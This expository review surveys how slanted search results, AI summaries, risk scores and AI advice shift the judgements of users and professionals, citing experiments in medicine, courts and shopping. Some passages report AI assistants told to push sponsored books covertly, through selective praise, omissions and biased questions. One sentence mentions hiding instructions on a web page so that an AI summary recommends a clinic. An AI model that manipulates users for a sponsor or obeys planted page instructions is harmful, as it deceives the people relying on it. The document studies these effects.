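Participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5, with or without summaries. Over 95% of each group noticed no change or were unsure whether anything had changed. In the opinion piece *No Cure Without Evidence?*, Radsch (2026) concludes that users "gain nothing measurable". That is a fair description of the survey, but satisfaction ratings do not measure whether people got the right answer or made a better decision. People with summaries were equally satisfied after opening fewer pages, so the summaries may have saved them some effort,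 although it is then odd that they did not rate searching as any easier.

The AI Mode group clicked even less and gave ratings about a point lower. Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory because so many people in the group left the study or found ways around the extension.

### Fewer chances to notice

Readers usually have to compare a summary with something else to notice that it is slanted. Agarwal and Sen's figures imply that people open at least one outside page in 28 of every 100 searches with a summary, compared with 46 when Google leaves it out. In the other 72 searches with a summary, they can check it only against what they already know and whatever they read on the results page. Links within the summary help little. Agarwal and Sen report in ProMarket that these attracted only about 8% of clicks.

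Fewer clicks mean fewer chances to notice slant, but they don't show how often people miss it. The experiment did not measure whether the summaries seemed one-sided, and their accuracy is a separate question. Many of the lost clicks may have been on pages that would only have confirmed a date or a definition. People weren't comparing sources carefully before, either. Even without a summary, more than half of these searches ended without a visit to an outside page, and with an average of 0.61 clicks, few people had two pages to compare.

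The answer-box experiments also show that people who click less are not always less aware of bias. People who saw a slanted box above a slanted list opened 3.4 pages on average, compared with 4.3 for those who saw only the list. Yet 27% of those who saw the box reported a bias, compared with 20% of those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The crude wording of the boxes may have made the bias easier to notice. A summary that simply leaves out the trials favouring exercises would be harder to catch.

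Noticing a slant may help people more when the other side is easy to find. With ranked lists, people who noticed the slant were swayed at least as much as those who didn't. With a slanted box above a balanced list, manipulation power was 12.5% among those who noticed and 44.4% among the rest. But only 23 people noticed, so the 12.5% figure depends on the choices of one or two of them.

### When a summary helps

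A summary that changes people's minds can also correct their mistakes. In Wu's experiment, the AI always answered factual questions correctly, although participants didn't know this. Their accuracy rose from 63.3% before they read its responses to 80.0% afterwards. The researchers had excluded ten people who scored below 50% on these questions, which may have raised the figures slightly. The experiment did not test wrong answers, but people who cannot tell them from right ones would presumably follow some of them too.

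Clear writing can help as well. The paper on answer boxes describes an experiment in which Ludolph and colleagues varied the vaccination information in a box on Google's results page. People who saw a version that was easier to understand knew more about vaccines afterwards and were less sceptical of them. They were also more critical of the quality of online information, so a ready-made answer does not necessarily make people less careful.

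Longer exchanges can change even firmly held beliefs. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines why conversations in which an AI offers reasons and evidence reduce belief in conspiracy theories. It tests whether part of the effect comes from asking people to explain a belief before they rate it, which may expose gaps in their understanding. In a conversation, an AI can also respond to a person's own reasons, which a summary above a list of links cannot do.

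How much a fair summary helps the patient with the injured knee depends on what she would have read otherwise. If she opens three links and all three describe trials that favoured surgery, she may become far too sure that surgery is better. A single sentence reporting that six of the ten trials favoured exercises would correct her as fully as reading all ten. None of Xu's summaries was even-handed, so that experiment measured the effect of one-sided summaries but not how much a fair one would help.

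## Scores, recommendations and alerts given to professionals

A doctor treating the patient with the injured knee also reads information that a machine has prepared. Unlike the patient, she has years of training, can examine the knee, and may have seen the same software make mistakes. Professionals sometimes do resist a misleading score or alert, as we might expect, since people who knew more about a subject were less affected by slanted search results and AI answers. But in some experiments, a bad recommendation made trained clinicians less accurate than they were with no machine.

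### How a score changes a professional's mind

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number one has already seen and adjust too little from it. A judge who would have put a defendant's risk of reoffending at 20% may settle on 35% after seeing a score of 50%, even if the score was calculated from the same file she had just read.

Software can encourage professionals to defer to it by presenting its answer first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment and confirm or modify it, so they never have to state a judgement of their own. They agree with it 96.8% of the time, although its positive predictive value is only 18%, meaning roughly four in five of the prisoners it flags do not reoffend.

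The high level of agreement between officials and RisCanvi doesn't prove anchoring. If RisCanvi rates most prisoners as low risk and officials would have done the same, the two will agree on nearly everyone even if the system has no influence on the officials. To tell whether it does, we would need to know what they would have decided without it.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to treat the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite other available evidence to the contrary. It differs from anchoring in that the person stops looking for that evidence or stops weighing it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that result. A doctor makes a commission error when she orders an invasive test because the software wrongly flagged a healthy patient. A pilot makes an omission error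 when he misses a fault because no warning light came on. Omission errors are probably harder to catch, since nothing on the screen prompts the person to check again.

Professionals may also feel less responsible for a decision that a machine recommended. Green and Chen cite earlier work that calls this a "moral buffer". An official who overrides a high score and turns out to be wrong may have to explain why, while one who followed it can point to the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that accountability to other people reduces automation bias, and that complex tasks and time pressure increase reliance on the machine. For example, a doctor with five minutes per patient has little time to look for reasons to doubt an alert.

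### Weight of advice

Researchers measure how far advice moves someone with a simple ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

The judge who moved her estimate from 20% to 35% after seeing a score of 50% gave the score a weight of (35 − 20) ÷ (50 − 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the score, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely. The ratio is unreliable when the advice is close to the initial estimate, because dividing by a small number makes a small change look large. Green and Chen left out cases where the advice and the initial estimate differed by less than 5 percentage points.

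A weight of 0.5 on the score is about right if the judge and the score are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, but it is too high if the score is wrong in a way the judge could have spotted.

Green and Chen used a version of this ratio in an experiment with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They built one risk assessment from the records of 47,141 American defendants and another from 206,913 loans. 1,156 people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial, and 732 predicted whether borrowers would default. Each person read 40 short profiles and earned more for accurate predictions. A prediction scored 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome was 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 30% for a defendant who attended court and was not rearrested therefore scored 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

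| Who made the prediction | Average score, defendants | Average score, loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the risk assessment | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People with the risk assessment | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The risk assessment alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The assessment helped participants, but they would have done better by copying it. They also couldn't tell when to rely on it. Green and Chen tried five ways of presenting it in each of the two tasks. In just one of the ten combinations, participants relied on it more when it was more accurate. In three others, all involving defendants, they relied on it less when it was more accurate.

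The assessment did not use race, but participants saw each defendant's race, as a judge would. When the assessment was higher than participants' unaided predictions, they gave it an average weight of 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. Suppose participants would predict 20% for two defendants, one black and one white, and the assessment gives 40% for both. At those weights, their average prediction would rise to 30% for the black defendant and about 22% for the white one.

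Race may not explain the whole difference, because the profiles differed in other ways. The black defendants in the sample averaged 4.6 previous arrests and the white defendants 2.2, and people may accept a high score more readily when the defendant has a long record. The size of the disparity also varies. It nearly vanished when participants made their own prediction before seeing the assessment, and in an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, the upward influence was only 25.9% stronger for black defendants.

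None of these participants were judges, but similar evidence comes from real courts. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in incarceration grew after judges began receiving risk scores. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants. Judges in whiter counties were also more likely to follow the scores.

### Removing group membership from the prediction

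Developers often leave race and gender out of a prediction to make decisions fairer. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that this can increase disparity when a prejudiced person uses the prediction.

Suppose a recruiter has to predict how applicants will score on a test of job skills. Half the applicants belong to group A, which averages 61, and half to group B, which averages 59. The recruiter believes that A averages 60 and B averages 50, so she thinks the gap is 10 points when it is 2. She is willing to update her beliefs and gives any evidence a weight of 0.75.

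A prediction that ignores group membership gives her the overall average, 60, for every applicant. She had expected an overall average of 55, so she revises it to 58.75, three quarters of the way to 60. But the prediction contains no information about the gap between the groups, so she keeps her 10-point gap and predicts 63.75 for A and 53.75 for B.

A prediction that uses group membership gives her 61 for A and 59 for B. She moves three quarters of the way toward each number, starting from 60 for A and 50 for B.

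| Basis of the prediction | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter alone | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Machine alone, ignoring group | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Recruiter using that prediction | 63.75 | 53.75 | 10 |
| Machine alone, using group | 61 | 59 | 2 |
| Recruiter using that prediction | 60.75 | 56.75 | 4 |

Leaving out group membership would cut the gap from 2 points to 0 if the company acted directly on the machine's predictions, but it raises the gap from 4 points to 10 when the recruiter decides.

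In this model, the gap that remains after she sees separate predictions is, on average,

(1 − w) × the gap she believes in + w × the true gap

where w is the weight she gives the evidence. With w = 0.75, that is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. Gillis and colleagues derive the weight from three quantities:

w = (n/2)τ² ÷ (σ² + (n/2)τ²)

n is the number of past cases behind the prediction, split equally between the groups, σ² measures how widely individual results vary, and τ² measures how unsure she is about each group's average. More data makes w larger and brings her closer to the truth. If she is certain of her prejudice, τ² is 0, so w is 0 and no prediction will change her mind.

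The argument holds only if the recruiter exaggerates the gap and the data are sound. If group B scored lower in the past because of discrimination, a group-specific prediction would lead her to expect the results of that discrimination. The model also leaves out possible legal or ethical reasons to withhold the information.

Gillis and colleagues asked 1,241 people to predict how others had done on a short maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with an average score for other test-takers. Some saw averages that combined men and women, and others saw separate averages. Participants who saw combined averages predicted higher scores for men overall, although women had done better. The predicted difference disappeared when participants saw separate averages.

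That fits the model, but the explanation seems to be different. When Gillis and colleagues compared men and women with the same mix of ages and education, participants who saw combined averages rated the two about equally, while those who saw separate averages for men and women rated women higher. Participants had apparently misjudged how age and education relate to maths scores, rather than assuming that women were worse at maths. These preliminary results show that information about gender can change a disparity, but they don't confirm that it does so by correcting prejudice.

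### Clinicians with faulty advice

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding and colleagues tested whether clinicians would resist a diagnostic model that was systematically wrong. They gave 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

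The clinicians judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations based on the X-ray images. The table gives the change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0%.

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
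| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The harm from the biased model was much larger than the benefit from the standard model. Explanations recovered about 2 points of the loss, but the margin of error ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. They may help somewhat, but they are very unlikely to recover the whole loss. Jabbour suggests one reason in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, which is that an explanation is useful only to a clinician who understands it.

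Experience seems to reduce the influence of wrong suggestions, but not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists thought the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with unaided readings, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice.

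Large language models could worsen automation bias because they write fluently and sound confident. The review calls this concern plausible but found no studies that had tested it directly. Other trials show that doctors follow incorrect advice from these models, even when the doctors have had training.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors had access to the original recommendations, and the other half had access to a version in which the researchers had planted errors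 in three of the six.

Doctors given the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if scores on the other three were unaffected, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that had them. Every doctor in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

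Citations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that answers dermatology questions and links its answers to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. After answering each one, they saw the assistant's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

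The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the assistant. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so the assistant was useful overall. But the sources mattered when it was wrong. Doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the sources supported the assistant's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did.

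The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which answers appeared to have support. A doctor who already found the assistant's answer persuasive may have judged its sources more generously. The citations may therefore have caused less of the difference than they appear to have.

### Good advice ignored

Several of these experiments used planted errors, so they reveal little about the harm done by rejecting correct advice, which can also be large. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reviews the results. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.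 GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

The doctors who had access to GPT-4 gained almost nothing from it, even though it outperformed them. They may have distrusted its answers, but they may also have asked in ways that didn't get its best ones. A doctor who asks a narrow question about one symptom can get a less useful reply than someone who gives the model the whole case.

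Later trials found larger benefits. *AI Consilium (2026)* describes one in which GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about managing patients, although the doctors took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors diagnosed more accurately with AI, whether it gave the first or second opinion. But doctors with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone in either trial. Green and Chen's experiment had the same result, which we should expect when people follow a more accurate adviser only some of the time.

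Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make a mistake, even when the tool is more accurate than the person. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasting, such as predicting which defendants will return to court, and automation bias in diagnosis. Even an excellent forecasting tool will often be wrong, so its users see many mistakes.

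Green and Chen describe judges in Kentucky and Virginia who often overrode risk assessments that recommended release, and who relied on the assessments less over time. The assessments produced no lasting increase in releases. Some of these overrides may have been justified, since a judge can consider things that a score leaves out, but frequent overrides limit how much a tool can change decisions.

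Advice may also have less influence in a working clinic than in an experiment. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks, not from live consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared clinical notes by doctors who received the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests, treatment plans or the other areas they examined.

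This is good evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments into their notes, but weaker evidence that the chatbot had no influence. A few changed diagnoses could matter a great deal to the patients involved without making the notes as a whole look different.

### Adding a person to check the machine

Institutions often keep a person in the process to catch the machine's mistakes, and some laws require it. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested how well this works. They asked 292 people, most of them students in Zurich, to predict how 20 American high-school students had done on a national maths test. Participants chose whether to get predictions from a statistical model or from another person, knowing the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the prediction unchanged, while others could adjust it first.

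People chose the model about 73% of the time when they could adjust its predictions, compared with 66% when they could not. The adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 percentiles to 18.0, but participants who could make adjustments were more confident in what they submitted.

Participants changed 63% of the predictions, so the small loss of accuracy came from changing the wrong ones rather than from laziness. They adjusted 60% of the predictions that were off by 26 percentiles or more, compared with 64% of the more accurate ones. When they did adjust the worst predictions, they also changed them by less, an average of 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3.

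A likely reason is that participants had only information that the model had also used. Each saw a profile with nine facts about the student, such as favourite subject and family background. If the model badly misjudged a student, the profile was probably misleading, and it would have misled the participant too. A teacher who knew the student might have caught the mistake.

### When people catch a mistake

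Professionals are more likely to catch a bad output when the task is easy enough for them to see the answer themselves, or when they have evidence the machine lacks.

*Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) tested the effect of difficulty. The researchers recruited 320 people online to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each participant judged 30 pairs, either ordinary or hard. Most participants gave an answer, saw a machine's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The researchers altered the suggestions so that they were right 95%, 50% or 5% of the time. The table gives participants' accuracy before and after they saw the suggestions.

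| Machine's accuracy | Ordinary pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% → 80% | 58% → 65% |
| 50% | 69% → 66% | 55% → 56% |
| 5% | 64% → 61% | 54% → 38% |

Participants mostly ignored the terrible machine on ordinary pairs, but on hard pairs it lowered their accuracy by 16 percentage points, more than twice as much as the excellent machine raised it. Anyone who realised how bad the terrible machine was could have been right 95% of the time by reversing its answers. But people who judged hard pairs found the accurate and inaccurate machines about equally useful, while those who judged ordinary pairs could tell the difference.

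Without a machine, people did only moderately worse on the hard pairs, getting 57% right compared with 67% of the ordinary pairs. Each group had only 20 people, so the smaller changes in the table may be due to chance. The results may also not carry over to real workplaces, because nobody would knowingly install a machine that is wrong 95% of the time. Still, a similar pattern appears among health professionals. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and that junior trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong outputs.

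The best evidence that professionals can resist wrong scores comes from a fault in a real system. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse and neglect. Starting in August 2016, software showed them a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk to the children. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was high enough, the software labelled the investigation mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

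The software sometimes calculated its inputs wrongly, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers took the scores into account but did not follow them blindly. After they began using the tool, they investigated 71% of the highest-risk reports, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest.

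These decisions also look sensible in hindsight. When workers investigated reports in that range, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that the software had wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all reports with that label. We don't know how many of the wrongly labelled reports they would have investigated anyway, but the need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from declining to investigate. Judges can also be better at catching errors in one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study from Maryland, where human mistakes had produced incorrect sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that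 were too lenient for violent offences.

Unlike Sele and Chugunova's participants, the call workers had heard or read the original allegation and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct information. They may have given more weight to what they already knew without ever noticing that a score was wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work after such a tool arrives would do as well, but they cannot tell from their data. Most of the errors were small, so the study does not test how workers would cope with a badly broken system.

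Feedback can make people worse at judging when to trust a machine. In one version of Green and Chen's experiment, participants learned what had happened after each prediction. They did worse than people who saw the same risk assessment without feedback and, in the defendant task, no better than people who had no assessment. After the first outcome, many began predicting risks of 0% or 100%. In the defendant task, the share of predictions that matched the assessment fell from 43% to an average of 26%.

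A single outcome is poor evidence about a probability. If the assessment correctly gives ten defendants a 30% risk, about three will miss court or be rearrested, and each of those cases will look like a mistake. A judge would need to see results for many similar defendants to learn whether the assessment was accurate. A radiologist can learn more from each biopsy result, because it shows whether the suspected cancer was there.

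Good early results can also make people less watchful. In another part of the face-matching study, the machine was right 95% of the time for the first third of the ordinary pairs, 50% for the second and 5% for the last. Among participants who did not know it was changing, final answers were 4 percentage points less accurate than first answers. Those told of each change, but not whether the new machine was better or worse, lost only 1 point. With 20 people in each group, that difference is only suggestive, but Dratsch's radiologists also performed badly after ten correct suggestions in a row.

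## Where the slant comes from, intended and unintended

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers introduced the slant themselves. In ordinary use, it may come from a company that wants people to choose its product, or from a clinic that writes its web page to rank highly. It can also arise when nobody intends it, because of what people have published on a subject, the words users search with, or the links earlier users clicked.

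### The Google Shopping case

According to *Antitrust* (2017), the European Commission's press release announcing its decision against Google, the company launched a price-comparison service called Froogle in 2004, when rivals were already established. The service did badly at first. An internal Google document from 2006 includes the words "Froogle simply doesn't work".

From 2008, Google favored its own comparison-shopping service over rivals on its results pages in Europe. It showed its service at or near the top, in boxes with pictures that it reserved for itself. It ranked rival comparison sites by criteria that pushed them down, and exempted its own service from those criteria. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page of results. The European Commission found that the first result on the second page gets only about 1% of clicks, so few shoppers would have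 reached a rival on the fourth.

Traffic to Google's service grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom and 35-fold in Germany after the practice began, but the service started from a low base and might have grown anyway. The falls in traffic to its rivals are better evidence of steering. Some rival sites suddenly lost 85% of their traffic in the United Kingdom, 80% in France and up to 92% in Germany after Google demoted them, and the Commission concluded that other factors could not explain the drops.

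In June 2017, the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for abusing its dominant position in 13 European countries. It ordered the company to position and display rivals by the same methods as its own service. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that Google appealed, arguing among other things that the Commission's analysis contained methodological errors. In 2021, the EU's General Court upheld the fine but annulled the part of the decision about general search, because the Commission had shown only that Google's conduct could harm competition in comparison shopping.

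Google lost its final appeal in September 2024. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained that a dominant company does not always break the law by favouring its own products, but that Google's conduct was discriminatory in the circumstances of this market (*The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*, 2024). The law firm Hammarskiöld reads the General Court's judgment as condemning the combination of promoting one service and demoting the others. Google told Euronews (2024) that it was disappointed and that its 2017 changes had since generated billions of clicks for more than 800 comparison services.

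The case is strong evidence that Google steered clicks, but weaker evidence that it changed what people bought. Someone who compares prices on Google's service may still buy the same kettle from the same shop as they would have otherwise.

### An assistant with a sponsor

A search page can promote a product by moving it or putting it in a box, while a conversational assistant can also argue for it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how much difference this makes. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book. (The researchers found afterwards that they could not deliver the books and paid people the price instead.)

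The software secretly chose one book in five at random to be "sponsored", so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. Some participants used an ordinary search page, which moved two sponsored books to the top of every ten results. The rest talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which showed its recommendations in a swipeable row. One version of the assistant put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other versions, the researchers told the assistant to persuade people to choose sponsored books.

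Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had promoted. Each participant's detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
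| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the search page had no clear effect. This is surprising given how strongly position affects clicks on Google, but people looking for something to read may browse further down a list than people looking for a fact. The neutral assistant did not do significantly better than the search page, so most of the effect came from what the persuasive assistants wrote rather than from the chat format.

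Participants scored poorly mainly because most didn't notice any bias. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive assistant reported any, but about 80% of the books that these few named were sponsored.

The researchers gave the models a goal but didn't tell them how to reach it. The models praised sponsored books in almost every case, often tied them to the reader's stated tastes, and wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about other books. They rarely made outright false claims. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant had added caveats about the competing books or described them flatly. This is only a correlation, since the models adapted their tactics to each conversation, but it fits the earlier point that a system can steer people by what it leaves out.

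The warning and labels made people better at spotting sponsored books, but more than half still chose one. That share fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups also took part in separate studies a few weeks apart, which makes this comparison slightly less reliable than the others.

To test whether people valued their choices, Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that the persuasive assistants had created genuine conviction. But most people preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so many of them cannot have cared much which book they had picked. People may be harder to persuade when they are spending their own money on a laptop or choosing a treatment. But a real advertiser could promote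 products that suit the customer, which should be easier to sell than random ones.

### Steering through questions

An assistant can also steer users through the questions it chooses to ask before it recommends anything. In September, Li (2026) tested this in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, using a simulation in which models and simple programs, rather than human shoppers, made all the choices.

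Each simulated shopper had hidden preferences about three features of a product and answered one question truthfully. A separate recommender then used the answer to choose between two products, without knowing which one had a sponsor.

In one of Li's examples, headphones A score 9 out of 10 on one feature and 4 for comfort, while headphones B score 4 and 10. Their batteries are equally good, and the sponsor sells B. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares mostly about the first feature, but a little more about comfort than about battery life, truthfully answers "comfort". Without telling her anything false, the system then recommends B based on her answer, although A suits her better by Li's measure, with a score of 0.76 against 0.525.

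Li ran 40 test cases with three kinds of instruction:

- When the assistant was told to ask a useful, neutral question, the system chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases.
- When it was told that the platform would benefit from one product but that it should remain helpful, the figure was still 40%.
- When it was told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, the figure rose to 70%. Twelve of the 40 shoppers ended up with a worse choice than after a neutral question, and none with a better one.

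The simulation shows that a biased question can be enough to steer a recommendation, but not how often this happens to real shoppers, who can volunteer what the assistant failed to ask. Merely mentioning the commercial interest changed nothing, which is mildly reassuring.

### Pages written to be found

Outsiders who can't set the ranking rule can still write pages to suit it. People have competed this way since the early days of web search. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (Poudel and Weninger, 2026) quotes a 1997 text by Anderson and Henderson about the contest for the top ten places, in which the best players "even know dirty ways" to displace their competitors.

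A surgical clinic might fill its page with the phrases that patients search for, or arrange for other websites to link to it. If a search engine counts these as signs of relevance, the page ranks higher even though its medical content hasn't changed. To get into an AI summary, the clinic might write a short, confident answer to a common question for the model to repeat. It could also hide instructions on the page for the model to recommend the clinic. Whether any of this works depends on the system, and search companies try to block the cruder methods.

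Being quoted in an AI summary may help the clinic more than ranking high. A patient who opens the clinic's page can see who wrote it and allow for the clinic's interest in selling operations. If she reads a claim from that page in an AI summary, it appears as part of the system's answer, and she may not check where it came from.

If the clinic's methods work on every search engine, a baseline that pools their results will miss this slant too.

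Writing for a search engine sometimes helps readers. A hospital that replaces "conservative management" with "exercises for a torn meniscus" helps patients find a page they need. Outsiders and operators can also act together, as when a company buys a prominent place in the results from the search engine's operator.

### Uneven sources

A system can treat every page alike and still produce a slanted list. Suppose that six of ten trials on a knee injury favoured exercises over surgery, but clinics have published 80 good pages about surgery and physiotherapists have published only 20 about exercises. A search engine that picks ten of these pages at random will show, on average, eight for surgery and two for exercises. That list reflects the balance of pages on the web, but it is heavily slanted towards surgery compared with the trials. Nobody intended this slant, which may arise only because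 surgeons have more money for websites.

Uneven sources may help explain why checking a story online can backfire. In the first study in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, people who searched for more information were 7.2 percentage points more likely to rate a true story as true, but also 5.7 points more likely to rate a false or misleading story as true. One possible reason is that a new false story may have few reliable pages to contradict it.

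### The user's own words

The search terms people type can also produce a slanted list. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this, with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people wrote search terms for six topics, including nuclear energy and future gas prices. A research assistant rated between 9% and 34% of the terms as one-sided, depending on the topic. The terms tended to lean towards what people already believed, although the correlations were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24.

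Few of them seem to have done this deliberately. In a similar study about the health effects of food and drink, only 8% said they had written their search term to confirm their belief.

Leung and Urminsky assigned search terms at random to measure the effect of wording. Some people searched Google for "Nuclear energy is good" and others for "Nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, opinions afterwards differed in the direction of the assigned term, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. The search results seem to have caused this difference, not the wording alone. When the researchers showed everyone the same results about caffeine but varied which search term they said had produced them, they found no difference in beliefs.

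The effect extended to a real choice. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who searched for the health benefits of caffeine chose to take home a caffeinated energy drink rather than a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who searched for its risks.

These experiments compare people who used opposite search terms, but most people's own terms are less extreme. In another study, people's beliefs about caffeine before a search predicted their beliefs afterwards only slightly more strongly when they wrote their own terms (slope 0.64) than when everyone used a balanced one (0.55). Wording therefore matters in ordinary use, but probably much less than the randomised comparison suggests.

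People who read ChatGPT's replies to opposite questions also came away with different beliefs, even though the replies acknowledged the other side. Chat may also encourage narrower questions. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), participants using ChatGPT began with a narrow or specific query in 33% of their entries, compared with 4% for those using Google. A specific question leaves less room for an unexpected answer, even if it isn't one-sided. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out that results matching a biased query can seem to validate it, much as flattery would.

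A loaded query does not always bring results that agree with it, however. In September 2024, Poudel and Weninger searched Google News, Bing News and DuckDuckGo News for 57 debated topics, adding "Biden", "Trump" or neither name. On all three services, adding "Trump" brought up more left-leaning sources. The search engines may have been balancing the query, or left-leaning outlets may have written more about Trump. Adding a name also changes the question, since someone who types "nuclear energy Trump" may want to know what Trump has said about nuclear energy. The study shows that a query's wording changes which sources appear, but it did not measure the effect on readers' beliefs.

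### When clicks become evidence

Search engines and online shops often treat clicks as a sign of what people find useful. But people click partly because of an item's position in the list, so an item can stay at the top because it was already there.

Suppose a search engine ranks two pages about a knee injury by their total clicks. The page about surgery went online a few days before the page about exercises and already has ten clicks. About 90% of searchers look at the first result and 60% look at the second. Of the people who look at the surgery page, 40% click it, compared with 50% for the exercise page.

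The surgery page therefore starts on top. In every 1,000 searches, it gets 0.9 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 360 clicks on average, and the exercise page gets 0.6 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 300.

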